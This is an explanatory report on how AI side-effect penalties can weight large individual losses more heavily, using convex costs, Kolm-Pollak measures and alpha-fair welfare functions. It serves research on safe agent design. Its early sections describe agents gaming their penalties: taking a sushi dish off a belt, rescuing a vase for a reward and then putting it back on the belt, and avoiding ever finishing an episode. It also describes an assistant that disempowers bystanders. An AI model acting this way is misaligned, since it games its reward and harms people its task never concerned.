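# Counting large individual losses more heavily in AI side-effect penalties: convex costs, prioritarian weights and alpha-fairness

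## Side-effect penalties and the loss each bystander bears

In AI safety research, a side effect is a change that an AI system makes to the world that its task did not call for. In the standard example, a robot carrying a box across a room breaks a vase because its designer never mentioned vases. One remedy is a side-effect penalty, in which the designer deducts from the system's score for damage it does outside its task, so that the robot scores higher if it walks around the vase. When the damage falls on several people, the designer also has to combine their losses into one number. The obvious way is to add them, which makes fifty people who lose one unit each count as much as one person who loses fifty. Moral philosophers and welfare economists have long had ways to reject that equivalence. They transform each person's loss, or each person's remaining welfare, before adding, so that large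 losses or badly-off people count for more.

### Agents, rewards and values

Most work on side effects uses the vocabulary of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program, the *agent*, learns by trial and error which behaviour earns the highest score. At each step the world is in some *state*, the agent takes an action, the world moves to a new state (partly by chance, in many problems), and the agent receives a number, the *reward*. A designer who wants a robot to hurry can give it −1 for every step. A *policy* is a rule that gives the agent's action in each state, or the probability of each action. The agent learns by adjusting its policy to raise the expected sum of rewards. One run, called an *episode*, ends in a terminal state, which the agent cannot leave and in which it earns no further reward.

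The *value function* of a policy gives, for each state s, the sum of rewards that an agent following the policy can expect from there on:

V(s) = E[r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …]

The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The discounted sum of rewards is called the *return*. If a robot receives −1 per step and γ = 1, a state seven steps from the exit is worth −7. The value of a state, V, can also be defined for someone other than the agent that is learning. The mathematics can therefore include other people's welfare, for example by measuring what a state is worth to a person who enters the room after the robot has left, given what that person wants and can do.

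### From impact to harm

Armstrong and Levinstein (2015), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, wrote the penalty in its plainest form:

U = u − μR

Here u scores the task, R grows with the AI's impact on the world, and μ sets how much impact matters relative to the task. Armstrong and Levinstein wanted u to have an upper bound and R to have none, so that no success at the task could outweigh an unlimited disturbance. Other papers use β instead of μ. This report uses λ, the *penalty weight*.

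A weighted penalty has an advantage over an outright ban. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) explain it with a vase and an omelette in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*. The agent can save a few steps by walking into the vase, but it has to break eggs to make the omelette. Both acts are irreversible, so a rule against irreversible acts forbids the omelette too. With a sensible weight λ, the penalty is larger than the small gain from the short cut and smaller than the large gain from cooking. In *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020) set the weight as high as they could while the agent still finished its task.

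These early penalties measured how much an agent disturbed the world or its own options, regardless of whether anybody minded the change. Armstrong and Levinstein suggested tracking millions or billions of variables, such as the air pressure in Dhaka. Krakovna and colleagues counted how many states the agent could still reach. Dario Amodei and co-authors had remarked that "If everyone likes a side effect, there's no need to avoid it." *Be Considerate* (Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2022) built on this remark and replaced impact with the welfare of other people and agents.

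In one of their simulated kitchens, the agent's cooking leaves traces of peanut, and the next cook has an allergy. Wiping the kitchen down takes one extra step, and disinfecting it takes two. An agent whose penalty depends on what the agent itself could cook next only wipes the surfaces, so the allergic cook cannot work there at all. An agent whose penalty uses the other cook's value function disinfects the kitchen, and the other cook loses nothing.

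*The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) has since tested a penalty on harmful favours in language-model agents that grant each other favours at the expense of an absent team. The penalty cut harm to that team among "trap" favours from 43.9 to 24.1 per cent, but it also reduced the share of requests the agents granted from 77.5 to 70.5 per cent.

### The baseline and the loss

A *bystander* is a person or another agent that the AI agent affects but does not work for. Bystanders can lose a lot even when the agent has no malice. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) trained an assistant to help one user in small simulated grid worlds with walls and movable boxes, where a bystander pursued their own goals. They measured how much the bystander's actions influenced what happened next, and compared this with the bystander's influence under a reference assistant,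 such as one that acts at random. Depending on the conditions, the trained assistant reduced the bystander's influence in 27 to 96 per cent of the generated worlds.

A bystander can be "worse off" only relative to some *baseline*, and each of the usual choices of baseline has its own problems. Krakovna and colleagues (2018) show what happens if the baseline is the state in which the agent started. In their example, a conveyor belt in a sushi restaurant carries a dish towards a hungry customer. Once the customer eats the dish, the starting state can no longer be reached, so the agent can avoid the penalty by taking the dish off the belt first.

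If the baseline is what would have happened had the agent done nothing throughout, the agent has no reason to interfere with the sushi, but it may have a reason to let a vase break. Krakovna and colleagues let an agent earn a reward for taking a vase off a belt that would have carried it to destruction. The vase would have broken without the agent, so an intact vase counts as a deviation, and the agent collects its reward and then puts the vase back on the belt. A penalty that counts only losses of welfare removes this motive, because rescuing the vase makes nobody worse off. It also does not deter the agent from putting the vase back, because the owner of the broken vase ends up exactly as well off as in the baseline.

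A penalty can also compare each step with what would have happened if the agent had skipped only its latest action. Krakovna and colleagues preferred this stepwise comparison in 2018, together with a forecast of delayed effects, but had changed their minds by 2020. Their counterexample is an agent that must leave a house to go to the store. When it opens the door, the forecast includes the wind knocking over a vase, and the agent is penalized. Once the door is open, the baseline forecast also includes the broken vase, so the agent gains nothing by closing the door behind it. They therefore recommend comparing with what would have happened if the agent had done nothing since the start of the episode.

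With a baseline in hand, let bᵢ be bystander i's welfare under the baseline and vᵢ the welfare that results from what the agent does. The *loss* is

ℓᵢ = max(0, bᵢ − vᵢ)

and an agent with an additive side-effect penalty maximises

task reward − λ(ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + … + ℓₙ).

The definition counts a person's loss as zero if they gain. This matters morally because it stops the agent from offsetting an injury to one person with a benefit to another, as it could if the designer had simply added up differences in welfare.

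### Three ways of being considerate

*Be Considerate* attaches its concern for others to the end of the episode. One agent learns; the others follow fixed policies and act only after it has finished, like students who use a shared kitchen one after another. The learning agent does not know exactly what the others want, so it works with a set of possible value functions V and a probability P(V) for each. These may belong to different people, or may be several guesses about a single person. An ordinary step earns c₁·r₁, where r₁ is the agent's own reward. A step that ends the episode in state s′ earns

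c₁·r₁ + γ·c₂·F(s′)

with F standing for the fortunes of the others. Alamdari and colleagues call the two multipliers "caring coefficients" and write them with the letter α; c₁ and c₂ leave α free for alpha-fairness, a family of welfare functions in which it has a settled meaning. At c₂ = 0 the agent is oblivious to everyone else. They try three definitions of F:

- expected return: the sum over V of P(V)·V(s′)
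- worst-case return: the smallest V(s′) among the value functions with positive probability
- negative change only: the sum over V of P(V)·min(V(s′), V(s₀)), where s₀ is the initial state

The negative-change version is a side-effect penalty in disguise. For any one value function, min(V(s′), V(s₀)) equals V(s₀) − max(0, V(s₀) − V(s′)), which is the starting value minus the loss. The agent cannot alter the starting value. So if γ = 1 and every episode ends, it maximises its own reward minus a probability-weighted sum of losses, with the initial state as baseline. For n bystanders with one equally likely value function each, and c₁ = 1, the penalty weight λ comes to c₂/n. (Each V is already an expectation, so these are losses in people's prospects and may differ from what actually befalls them.)

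An agent penalized for harm only at the end has an incentive never to finish. Alamdari and colleagues prove, for the expected-return version, that this incentive disappears if there is no discounting, every step carries a penalty and some policy is certain to finish, because the step penalties from endless delay then exceed any final penalty.

With c₁ = 1, the coefficient c₂ sets how much of its own score the caring agent will give up for each point another agent gains. In the preprint of *Be Considerate*, Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021) had two agents act at once, both building a box in a workshop with a single key. If the caring agent keeps the key, it scores −24 and the other agent scores −123. Returning the key lowers its own score by one point, to −25, and raises the other's by 90, to −33, so it returns the key once c₂ exceeds 1/90. Above c₂ = 1, it also lets the other agent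 use the key first, which only swaps their scores.

The definitions of F lead to different behaviour in an experiment with a doll. Six agents, each with its own entrance to a small grid, want to play with the doll and then leave the way they came, with a reward of −1 per step. Agent 1 goes first, with c₁ = 1 and c₂ = 10, and its reward gives equal probability to each agent's value function. If it ignores the others, it takes the doll with it when it leaves. Under expected return, it leaves the doll as close as possible to the majority. Under worst-case return, it picks the spot that minimises the distance to the furthest agent. Under negative change only, it leaves the doll where it was, because moving it would lengthen agent 6's walk. Expected return favours moving the doll because the majority's shorter walks outweigh agent 6's longer one, but negative change only cuts off each agent's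 change at zero, so those gains cannot offset agent 6's loss.

The example uses one map with no chance events, and Alamdari and colleagues present it as a qualitative illustration. It shows what each formula rewards, but it doesn't show how often the formulas would disagree in a house or an office, where somebody would first have to find out the value functions and put them on a common scale.

### A hundred small losses or one large one

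Suppose an agent can complete its task in two ways. A hundred bystanders each start with a welfare of 60, which is also the baseline. Action A lowers each bystander's welfare by 1. Action B lowers one bystander's welfare by 50 and does not affect the other ninety-nine.

| | Action A | Action B |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of losses | 100 | 50 |
| Largest single loss | 1 | 50 |
| Average remaining welfare | 59 | 59.5 |
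| Lowest remaining welfare | 59 | 10 |

An agent that minimises the sum of losses picks B, and so does one that maximises the expected return of the others, since the average is higher under B. Many people would find this choice repugnant, because it seems fair to impose a slight nuisance on everybody to keep one person from losing five-sixths of what she has.

Raising the penalty weight λ can stop the agent from acting, but it cannot change who bears the loss by making the agent prefer A to B, because λ multiplies both actions' total losses alike. Suppose either action earns 200 for the task and inaction earns nothing. At λ = 1, A is worth 100 and B 150. At λ = 3, A is worth −100 and B 50. At λ = 5, both are negative and the agent stays idle.

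*Be Considerate* also allows a separate coefficient for each person, but this works only if the designer knows beforehand who would be harmed. In the paper's example, a neighbour's garden lies on the agent's shortest path, and she loses 20 whenever somebody tramples it. If her coefficient is 0, the agent walks through the garden. If it is 1, the agent goes round, and if it is 10, the agent builds a fence at a cost of 50. The method suits this case because the garden doesn't move, so the designer knows whom to protect. In the running example, tripling one person's coefficient raises the penalty for ruining her to 150, against 102 for action A. But if the agent can ruin somebody else instead, the penalty is 50 again.

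Alamdari and colleagues mention a worst-case version for identified individuals, which rewards the agent according to the expected return of whoever would be worst off; the 2021 preprint gives the formula. This is *maximin*, the rule that ranks outcomes by their worst-off member. (Its counterpart for losses, minimax loss, considers only the largest loss.) Maximin chooses A, since the worst-off person gets 59 rather than 10. But it ignores everyone else, so it ranks taking 49 from each of the hundred people above taking 50 from one. Neither version of the paper proposes anything between the plain sum and the worst case.

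Later work by the group comes closer. *Remembering to Be Fair* (Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2023) studies fairness over a whole history of decisions. It lists the sum, the minimum and the product of people's utilities as ways to combine them, and leaves the choice open. *Being Considerate as a Pathway Towards Pluralistic Alignment for Agentic AI* (Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2024) suggests a generalised Gini welfare function, which ranks people by expected return and gives larger weights to those who are worse off, but it includes no experiment with the function. *Fair Resource Allocation in Weakly Coupled Markov Decision Processes* (2024) explains that this function becomes the utilitarian rule when the weights are equal and maximin when all the weight is on the worst-off person.

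A family of weightings exists between the extremes, and a modest tilt towards the lowest rank is enough to reverse the result in the running example. Let w be the lowest rank's share of the total weight. Action A leaves a weighted average of 59 and action B leaves 60 − 50w, so A wins once w exceeds 2 per cent, compared with 1 per cent under equal weights. But the weights depend only on rank. If the person at the bottom keeps the same rank, each unit of her loss carries the same weight whether she has lost 2 or 50, even though action B is objectionable because of the size of her loss.

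Outside side-effect research, *Quantifying Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) starts from a causal definition of harm and also finds that summing each individual's expected harm can give counterintuitive or inappropriate answers. The designer can keep the sum and still avoid favoring B by changing each person's number before adding. The change could make each further unit of loss to the same person count more than the last, or it could give a unit of welfare more weight the less the person has left.

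## Convex costs on each person's loss

To make further losses to the same person count for more, the designer can pick a convex cost function φ and apply it to each bystander's loss before adding, so that the agent maximises

task reward − λ(φ(ℓ₁) + φ(ℓ₂) + … + φ(ℓₙ)).

If φ(ℓ) = ℓ, this is the additive penalty again. If φ(ℓ) = ℓ², the penalty is 50 when fifty people lose one unit each and 2,500 when one person loses fifty units.

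The function φ must meet three conditions. It must be zero at zero, so that people the agent leaves unharmed add nothing to the penalty. It must be increasing, so that a larger loss always adds more. And it must be convex, which means that an extra loss of a given size adds at least as much when it falls on someone who has already lost more. In symbols, φ(y + d) − φ(y) ≥ φ(x + d) − φ(x) whenever y > x and d > 0.

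The slope of φ at a person's current loss, φ′(ℓᵢ), is the weight on a very small further loss to her. For φ(ℓ) = ℓ² the slope is 2ℓ, so a slight harm to someone who has lost 40 gets twenty times as much weight as the same harm to someone who has lost 2. This weight depends only on the person's own loss, unlike the rank weights of a generalised Gini function, which depend on how her loss compares with other people's.

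### Moving loss from one person to another

Welfare economists test measures of inequality with the Pigou–Dalton principle. If a richer person gives money to a poorer one, and the gift is too small to make the giver the poorer of the two, the new distribution must not count as worse. For losses, the equivalent transfer moves part of the loss from the person who loses more to the person who loses less. In *Comparing Distributions of Environmental Outcomes for Regulatory Environmental Justice Analysis*, Maguire and Sheriff (2011) state the premise for pollution, which is that it is always desirable to shift a unit of it from a highly exposed person to a less exposed one.

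Every convex cost obeys this principle, and the proof is short. Suppose one person has lost x and another has lost more, y. The agent can shift an amount d from the heavier loser to the lighter one, with d small enough that y − d is still at least x + d. Leaving λ aside, the penalty changes by

[φ(x + d) − φ(x)] − [φ(y) − φ(y − d)].

The left bracket is the penalty added by increasing the smaller loss, and the right bracket is the penalty removed by reducing the larger one. Each is the rise in φ over an interval of length d. The first interval starts at x and the second at y − d, which is no lower than x, so by convexity the left bracket cannot exceed the right one and the total penalty cannot go up. If the slope of φ keeps rising (strict convexity) and y − d is greater than x, the total goes down. For instance, if the penalty is the square of each loss and the losses are 50 and 0, moving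 ten units from the larger loss to the smaller lowers the total from 2,500 to 1,600 + 100 = 1,700.

The transfer principle does not determine which action is worse in the running example, where action A takes 1 unit from each of a hundred people and action B takes 50 from one of them. Spreading B's loss evenly would take half a unit from each person, and any convex cost would rate that no worse than B. But A takes a whole unit from each person, so its total loss is twice B's. Whether avoiding B's concentrated loss justifies doubling the total depends on how sharply φ curves.

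### Powers of losses

The power family sets φ(ℓ) = ℓ^p, with p at least 1, and gives the next unit a weight of pℓ^(p−1). Action A costs 100 × 1^p = 100 whatever p is, and action B costs 50^p. At p = 1 this gives 100 against 50, and the agent picks B. At p = 2 it gives 100 against 2,500, and the agent picks A. The two costs are equal when 50^p = 100, which happens at

p = ln 100 / ln 50 ≈ 1.18.

So a mild curvature is enough. At that value, the next unit of loss counts exactly twice as much for someone who has lost 50 units as for someone who has lost 1.

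A sum of squared losses is hard to interpret because its units are squared too. Averaging the powers and taking the p-th root brings the number back to ordinary units of loss:

M_p = [(ℓ₁^p + ℓ₂^p + … + ℓₙ^p)/n]^(1/p)

For a fixed number of people, this *power mean* ranks actions in the same order as the sum of powers. Economists call it an *equally distributed equivalent*, which is the loss that would be just as bad as the actual losses if everybody bore it. At p = 2, the power mean for action B is 5, so ruining one person in a hundred is as bad as taking 5 from all hundred.

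At p = 1 the power mean is the plain average, and as p grows it tends to the largest loss, m. No one loses more than m, so M_p cannot exceed m. At least one person loses m, so the average of the powers is at least m^p/n, and M_p is at least m·n^(−1/p). As p increases, n^(−1/p) approaches 1, so M_p approaches m. For action B the power mean rises from 0.5 at p = 1 to 31.5 at p = 10 and 47.7 at p = 100. The limit is minimax loss, which satisfies the transfer principle only weakly. If the largest loss is 50, moving ten units of loss from someone who has lost 40 to someone who has lost 10 leaves it unchanged.

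Planners have long used this family. In *A Parametric, Second-Order Cone Representable Model of Fairness for Decision-Making Problems*, Sundar, Deka and Bent (2024) list vehicle routing, facility siting and nurse rostering among the family's applications. They treat p = 1 as the utilitarian end and p = ∞ as the min-max end.

### Exponentials of losses

The exponential family sets

φ(ℓ) = (e^(κℓ) − 1)/κ

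with κ above zero. Subtracting 1 makes the cost zero at zero. Dividing by κ gives it a slope of exactly 1 there, so the first sliver of anybody's loss counts as it does in the plain sum, whereas under a power cost with p above 1 it counts for almost nothing. The weight on the next unit is e^(κℓ), which doubles with every (ln 2)/κ units of loss. As κ shrinks towards zero, the cost tends to ℓ itself.

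Actions A and B receive the same penalty when 100(e^κ − 1) = e^(50κ) − 1. Solving this numerically gives κ of about 0.026, at which the weight on a person's next unit of loss doubles roughly every 27 units.

| Cost function | Action A | Action B | Lower cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | 100 | 50 | B |
| Power, p = 1.1 | 100 | 73.9 | B |
| Power, p = 1.5 | 100 | 353.6 | A |
| Power, p = 2 | 100 | 2,500 | A |
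| Exponential, κ = 0.01 | 100.5 | 64.9 | B |
| Exponential, κ = 0.05 | 102.5 | 223.6 | A |
| Exponential, κ = 0.1 | 105.2 | 1,474.1 | A |

Exponential costs have an equally distributed equivalent as well, with a logarithm in place of the root:

K = (1/κ) · ln[(e^(κℓ₁) + e^(κℓ₂) + … + e^(κℓₙ))/n]

This formula is built on the logarithm of a sum of exponentials, or *log-sum-exp*, which is often called a soft maximum because the largest term soon dwarfs the others. According to *Quantum Tilted Loss in Variational Optimization* (2026), the log-sum-exp of n numbers is at least the largest of them and exceeds it by at most ln n. K therefore lies between m − (ln n)/κ and m, and like the power mean it tends to the largest loss as curvature grows. For action B, K is 9.1 at κ = 0.1, 45.4 at κ = 1 and 49.5 at κ = 10.

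Machine-learning researchers use the same formula for a different kind of loss, the error on a single example. A learning program normally minimises the average of these errors over the data. Li, Beirami and colleagues (2021), in *On Tilted Losses in Machine Learning*, replace that average with K, write t for κ, and call the method tilted empirical risk minimisation. At t = 0 the program minimises the average error, and as t grows it approaches minimising the largest error. They use a positive t, among other things, to keep a model from performing badly for some subgroup.

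The program uses the gradient of K to determine which way to adjust itself. The effect arises because this gradient is a weighted average of the gradients of the individual losses, with weights proportional to e^(κℓ). The person whom action B ruins has 1 per cent of the total weight under the plain average but 60 per cent at κ = 0.1, with the other ninety-nine people sharing the rest.

Li and colleagues also use negative values of t, which reduce the influence of the largest errors, as a statistician may want when the outliers are faulty data. Faulty estimates are a concern for convex costs too, since if an agent badly overestimates one bystander's loss, the mistaken figure will dominate its penalty just as a real disaster would. Very high curvature also makes training harder. Li and colleagues prove that, for large t, how abruptly the gradient can change grows in proportion to t, so a learning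 program must take smaller steps.

If outcome probabilities replace population shares, K becomes the entropic risk measure of mathematical finance. *Generalization and Robustness of the Tilted Empirical Risk* (2024) makes this connection and cites Howard and Matheson (1972) for it.

### Kolm–Pollak measures of environmental burdens

Economists call K the Kolm–Pollak equally distributed equivalent. In environmental policy they apply it to burdens that fall on people, so that literature is closer to the side-effect penalty than work on errors in data is.

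*A Scalable Optimization Approach for Equitable Facility Location* (Horton, Logan and colleagues, 2024) uses this measure, K, to choose sites for supermarkets. A resident's burden is the distance to the nearest open one. Minimising the average distance can leave a few people many miles from a shop, while minimising the longest distance ignores everyone else's journey. The paper gives examples with four residents whose distances average 100. If all four travel 100, K is 100. If two travel nothing and two travel 200, K is 124 with a moderate aversion to inequality. If one travels 400 and the others nothing, K is 142.9 at one level of aversion and 389 at a level fifty times as strong. *Hundreds of grocery outlets needed across the United States* (2024) applies the same measure to supermarket access across American cities.

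To minimise K, Horton and colleagues minimise the sum of the exponentials, because the logarithm and the constant factors do not change which choice of sites is best. Each resident's term depends only on her own distance, so a computer can calculate all the terms in advance, and the remaining problem has the same form as minimising an average. This is not possible with rank weights, because nobody's weight is known until the program has sorted everyone. Horton and colleagues report that, within two hours, a specialised algorithm for rank-weighted distances solved about a quarter of test problems with 500 residential areas and 500 sites. Their own data sets include up to 30,094 areas and 8,274 possible sites.

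### Setting the total against the task reward

A planner who only wants to rank distributions can use either the sum of transformed losses or its equally distributed equivalent. But a side-effect penalty is also subtracted from a task reward, so the choice between the two can change the agent's decision. Suppose B is the only way to do the task, the task earns 200, inaction earns nothing, and λ = 1. With the sum of squares as the penalty, B is worth 200 − 2,500 = −2,300, and the agent stays idle. With M₂ as the penalty, B is worth 200 − 5 = 195, and the agent goes ahead.

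A higher λ would stop it, but the λ required depends on how many people the designer counts. If there are 10,000 bystanders instead of 100, and B still ruins only one of them, M₂ falls from 5 to 0.5, while the sum of squares stays at 2,500. Counting more people who were never at risk lowers the average but not the sum, so the sum is better when the designer cannot say in advance how many people will be nearby.

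The equally distributed equivalent, however, is less sensitive to error. *An Axiomatic Theory of Provably-Fair Welfare-Centric Machine Learning* (Cousins, 2021) proves that when p is at least 1, the power mean never shifts by more than the largest error in any single loss. If the agent mistakes a loss of 50 for one of 51, the sum of squares rises by 101, while M₂ rises from 5 to 5.1.

Horton and colleagues worked out the exchange rate between the two forms for exponentials, because some of their sites were less welcome than others. Advocacy groups used the model to plan early voting before the 2024 presidential election, and in one Georgia county they wanted a fire station or a church on the list only if it improved access a good deal. That calls for a charge on each such site, in the same units as distance. Written with a positive κ, their result is that raising K by σ is equivalent to adding

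n · e^(κK) · (e^(κσ) − 1)

to the sum of exponentials. The amount grows with K. If a designer subtracts the sum from the task reward, the agent therefore needs a larger extra reward to justify the same rise in K when losses are already heavy.

### Cousins's axioms for malfare

Powers and exponentials are only two of the many convex functions a designer could choose. One way to narrow the choice is to list conditions that any reasonable aggregate of losses should meet and see which functions remain. Cousins does this for *malfare*, his word for an aggregate of losses that is to be minimised. He has in mind machine-learning models that serve several groups, so each of his losses is a group's average error, but the mathematics is the same for individual people. He starts from five standard conditions:

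- Monotonicity: if somebody's loss grows and nobody's shrinks, malfare rises.
- Symmetry: it makes no difference which person bears which loss.
- Continuity: a tiny change in the losses cannot reverse a clear ranking.
- Independence of unconcerned agents: people who lose the same amount under both options have no influence on which option ranks as worse.
- Independence of common scale: multiplying every loss under both options by the same positive number leaves their ranking as it was.

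He adds two conditions about units. Multiplying all losses by some number must multiply malfare by that number, and malfare must be 1 when everyone loses 1. Cousins proves that an aggregate satisfying all seven is a power mean. This still allows values of p below 1, which favour concentrating losses on a few people. Adding the transfer principle for losses rules those out and leaves only the power means with p of at least 1. (Minimax loss is the limit of this family, and fails strict monotonicity, since a lighter loser's loss can grow without changing the maximum.)

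The condition about common scale is the one that singles out powers. With three or more people, the four conditions before it already imply that one can rank options by a sum of φ(ℓᵢ) for some increasing function φ. How such a sum trades a small loss to one person against a small loss to another depends on the ratio of their weights, φ′(x)/φ′(y). If multiplying every loss by c must leave all these trade-offs alone, then

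φ′(cx)/φ′(cy) = φ′(x)/φ′(y)

for all x, y and c, and this holds only if the slope of φ is itself proportional to a power of the loss.

Exponential costs fail the test because rescaling every loss can reverse the agent's preference. At κ = 0.05, the total cost is 102.5 for A and 223.6 for B, so the agent prefers A. If every loss is a tenth as large, the totals are 10.0 for A and 5.7 for B, and the agent prefers B. With a power cost, dividing every loss by ten divides both totals by 10^p, so the preference does not change.

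Cousins concludes that the power mean is "effectively the only reasonable family" of such functions. That is too strong, since a designer can reasonably give up one of the conditions. Gini malfare, for example, weights people by rank. It gives up the independence of unconcerned agents, because a person whose loss is the same under both options can still affect the others' ranks and therefore their weights. A later paper, *To Pool or Not To Pool* (Cousins, Kumar and Venkatasubramanian, 2024), acknowledges that Gini malfare and mixtures of the average with the worst case arise from their own axioms, and it remains neutral about the choice.

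### Equal additions and the baseline

Exponential costs keep four of the five standard conditions but replace the one about common scale with the condition that the ranking of two options must stay the same when everyone's loss grows by the same amount. By the same argument about slopes, the ratio φ′(x + c)/φ′(y + c) must now equal φ′(x)/φ′(y), and only exponential costs and the plain sum satisfy this. *Protected Income and Inequality Aversion* (2024) states the same contrast for the equally distributed equivalents of incomes, where the power version is scale invariant and the exponential version is translation invariant.

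Maguire and Sheriff see no unambiguous reason to prefer either property, though they note an argument against measures that ignore scale. If two people's incomes double and prices stay the same, the gap in what they can buy also doubles, but a measure based on proportions stays the same. Among convex costs, only the plain sum has both properties.

In a side-effect penalty, raising everyone's baseline by the same amount adds that amount to every loss. Suppose the baseline in the running example rises from 60 to 70, perhaps because the designer now uses a forecast of what would have happened without the agent. Action A now takes 11 from each of the hundred people, and action B takes 60 from one and 10 from each of the others. With p = 1.5, the penalty is 3,648 for A and 3,595 for B, so the agent switches from A to B, although each action leaves everyone with the same welfare as it did before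 the baseline changed. Cousins shows that as the common addition grows without limit, the power mean minus that addition tends to the plain average of the original losses, whatever the value of p. A large loss common to everyone can therefore cancel the protection that the curvature was meant to provide.

With exponential costs, an extra loss of 10 for everyone multiplies every e^(κℓ) by e^(10κ), so the choice between A and B stays the same. The choice can change once a loss reaches zero, because losses cannot be negative. If the baseline falls to 59, action A no longer harms anyone, and every cost function favours it, including those that favoured B when the baseline was 60.

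Exponentials also give the same ranking whether one measures what people have lost or what they have left. If everyone has the same baseline b and nobody gains, then ℓᵢ = b − vᵢ, and

e^(κℓᵢ) = e^(κb) · e^(−κvᵢ).

The factor e^(κb) is the same for everyone, so minimising the sum of e^(κℓ) over losses is equivalent to minimising the sum of e^(−κv) over remaining welfare. Horton and colleagues call this the mirror property. They illustrate it with air quality, where a ranking should not depend on whether analysts measure the carbon dioxide in the air or its absence.

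Sheriff and Maguire (2013), in *Ranking Distributions of Environmental Outcomes Across Population Groups*, point out that under inequality measures based on proportions, replacing each person's chance of getting cancer with the chance of not getting it can change which of two distributions looks more equal. Sheriff and Maguire (2020), in *Health Risk, Inequality Indexes, and Environmental Justice*, nevertheless identify preferences under which tools designed for incomes can rank harms appropriately. If a designer raises each person's outcome to a power, the agent may act differently depending on whether the outcome is measured as loss or as remaining welfare, even when every bystander starts from the same level.

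## Concave transforms of remaining welfare: Atkinson and alpha-fairness

If one person's welfare falls from 60 to 10 and another's falls from 600 to 550, both lose 50, and a convex cost penalises the agent equally for each. A designer who thinks the fall to 10 is worse can apply a *concave welfare transform* g to the welfare each person has left. This function rises with welfare, but more slowly the more welfare a person already has. An agent that maximises g(u₁) + g(u₂) + … + g(uₙ), where uᵢ is person i's welfare, gives more weight to a unit of welfare when it goes to someone who has little.

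### The alpha-fair family

The best-known family of such functions has a single parameter α, which is zero or more:

g(u) = u^(1−α)/(1−α) if α ≠ 1

g(u) = log u if α = 1

In both cases the slope of g is u^(−α), which is the weight on a small change in a person's welfare. Someone with half as much welfare as another person gets twice the weight at α = 1 and four times the weight at α = 2. When α is above 1, u^(1−α) falls as u rises, but g still rises because the divisor, 1 − α, is negative.

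The logarithm also belongs to this family. Si Salem, Iosifidis and Neglia (2022), in *Enabling Long-term Fairness in Dynamic Resource Allocation*, write the function as (u^(1−α) − 1)/(1−α), which tends to log u as α approaches 1. The extra constant, −1/(1−α), is the same for everybody and does not affect how outcomes rank.

At α = 0 the total is the plain sum of welfare. At α = 1 it is a sum of logarithms, which ranks outcomes in the same order as the *Nash product* u₁u₂…uₙ, named after John Nash's 1950 theory of bargaining. Rescaling one person's welfare does not change the ranking, because it multiplies every product by the same factor. As α grows without limit, the ranking approaches maximin.

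### From incomes to networks

Blanco and Gázquez (2022), in *Fairness in maximal covering location problems*, trace this family of transforms to the economist Anthony Atkinson's 1970 article "On the Measurement of Inequality". The family appeared in telecommunications thirty years later, in *Fair End-to-End Window-Based Congestion Control*. In that paper, Mo and Walrand (2000) wanted computers to share the internet's lines fairly without explicit signals from routers. Under TCP, the usual protocol, connections with long round trips through many bottlenecks got lower transmission rates than the others.

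Engineers already had two standards of fairness for this problem. Under *max-min fairness*, nobody's rate can rise without lowering the rate of someone whose rate is the same or lower. This is stricter than maximin because, once the worst-off can gain nothing more, it also protects the second-worst-off. *Proportional fairness* maximises the sum of the logarithms of the rates. Mo and Walrand used the alpha-fair function to cover both standards and the range between them.

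They illustrate the conflict with two links in a row. A long connection crosses both links, and each link also carries a short connection of its own. Suppose each link has a capacity of 1. If the long connection sends at rate x, each short one can send at 1 − x, so a unit for the long connection costs the short ones two units between them. The alpha-fair choice makes x^(−α) equal to 2(1 − x)^(−α), which gives

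x = 1/(1 + 2^(1/α)).

As α approaches zero, the long connection gets nothing and total traffic reaches its maximum of 2. The long connection gets a third at α = 1 and 0.41 at α = 2. As α goes to infinity, all three connections get a half, and total traffic falls to 1.5. Mo and Walrand call it controversial which of these is fair, because the equal split gives the long connection more of the network's resources than either of the others. The dispute doesn't arise when everyone shares a single link, because giving one user an extra unit takes exactly one unit from the rest, and every strictly concave g leads to equal shares.

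Their proof that the limit is max-min fair starts by supposing that it is not. Then some user could gain a small amount if a better-off user on each of her full links gave up the same amount, and she would still have less than any of them afterwards. The weight on each of their losses, divided by the weight on her gain, is a ratio of two slopes of the function, and it equals a number below 1 raised to the power α. This ratio shrinks to zero as α grows, so for large enough α her gain outweighs all the losses together, however many full links she uses. The rates therefore do not maximise the function as supposed, which is a contradiction.

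In a simulation of five connections, Mo and Walrand's protocol for α = 1 gave throughputs between 3,479 and 4,373, compared with 2,159 to 6,723 under a common version of TCP. They considered their algorithm for higher α more theoretically than practically interesting, because queue lengths varied too much.

### Two sets of axioms

Lan, Kao and colleagues (2010), in *An axiomatic theory of fairness in network resource allocation*, stated five axioms for a measure of fairness and constructed a family of measures that satisfy them. Special cases include alpha-fairness, entropy and Jain's index, which equals 1 when everyone receives the same amount. The measures are Schur-concave, which means that evening out a distribution without changing its total never lowers the score. They also used the axioms to interpret the engineers' saying that "larger α is more fair", and constructed an alternative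 set of axioms that takes efficiency into account.

Cousins's axioms lead to the same functions by a shorter argument. His five standard conditions on malfare apply unchanged to welfare, and they again leave only powers and the logarithm. Only the transfer principle changes direction, since moving welfare from a richer person to a poorer one must now never lower the total. Cousins shows that this restricts the power p to 1 or below, whereas the corresponding principle for losses required 1 or above. With α = 1 − p, the fair welfare functions are the alpha-fair ones.

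These functions have since entered discussions of AI. In *Fairness through Social Welfare Optimization*, Chen and Hooker (2022) propose social welfare functions as objectives for automated decisions such as mortgage lending, and cite reinforcement learning work that replaces the ordinary reward with such a function.

### The exchange rate between two people

Suppose person i has less than person j. The weights on their next units are uᵢ^(−α) and uⱼ^(−α), so a small gain to i exactly offsets a loss to j that is

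(uⱼ/uᵢ)^α

times as large. If i has 20 and j has 80, the rate is 1 at α = 0, 2 at α = 0.5, 4 at α = 1 and 16 at α = 2. An agent that must burden one of the two will burden the richer person at α = 1 unless that would do roughly four times as much damage.

The rate is exact only for very small changes, because the weights change with welfare. If the poorer person gains a full unit, from 20 to 21, the richer one can lose 3.8 units at α = 1 and 12.8 at α = 2 before the total drops.

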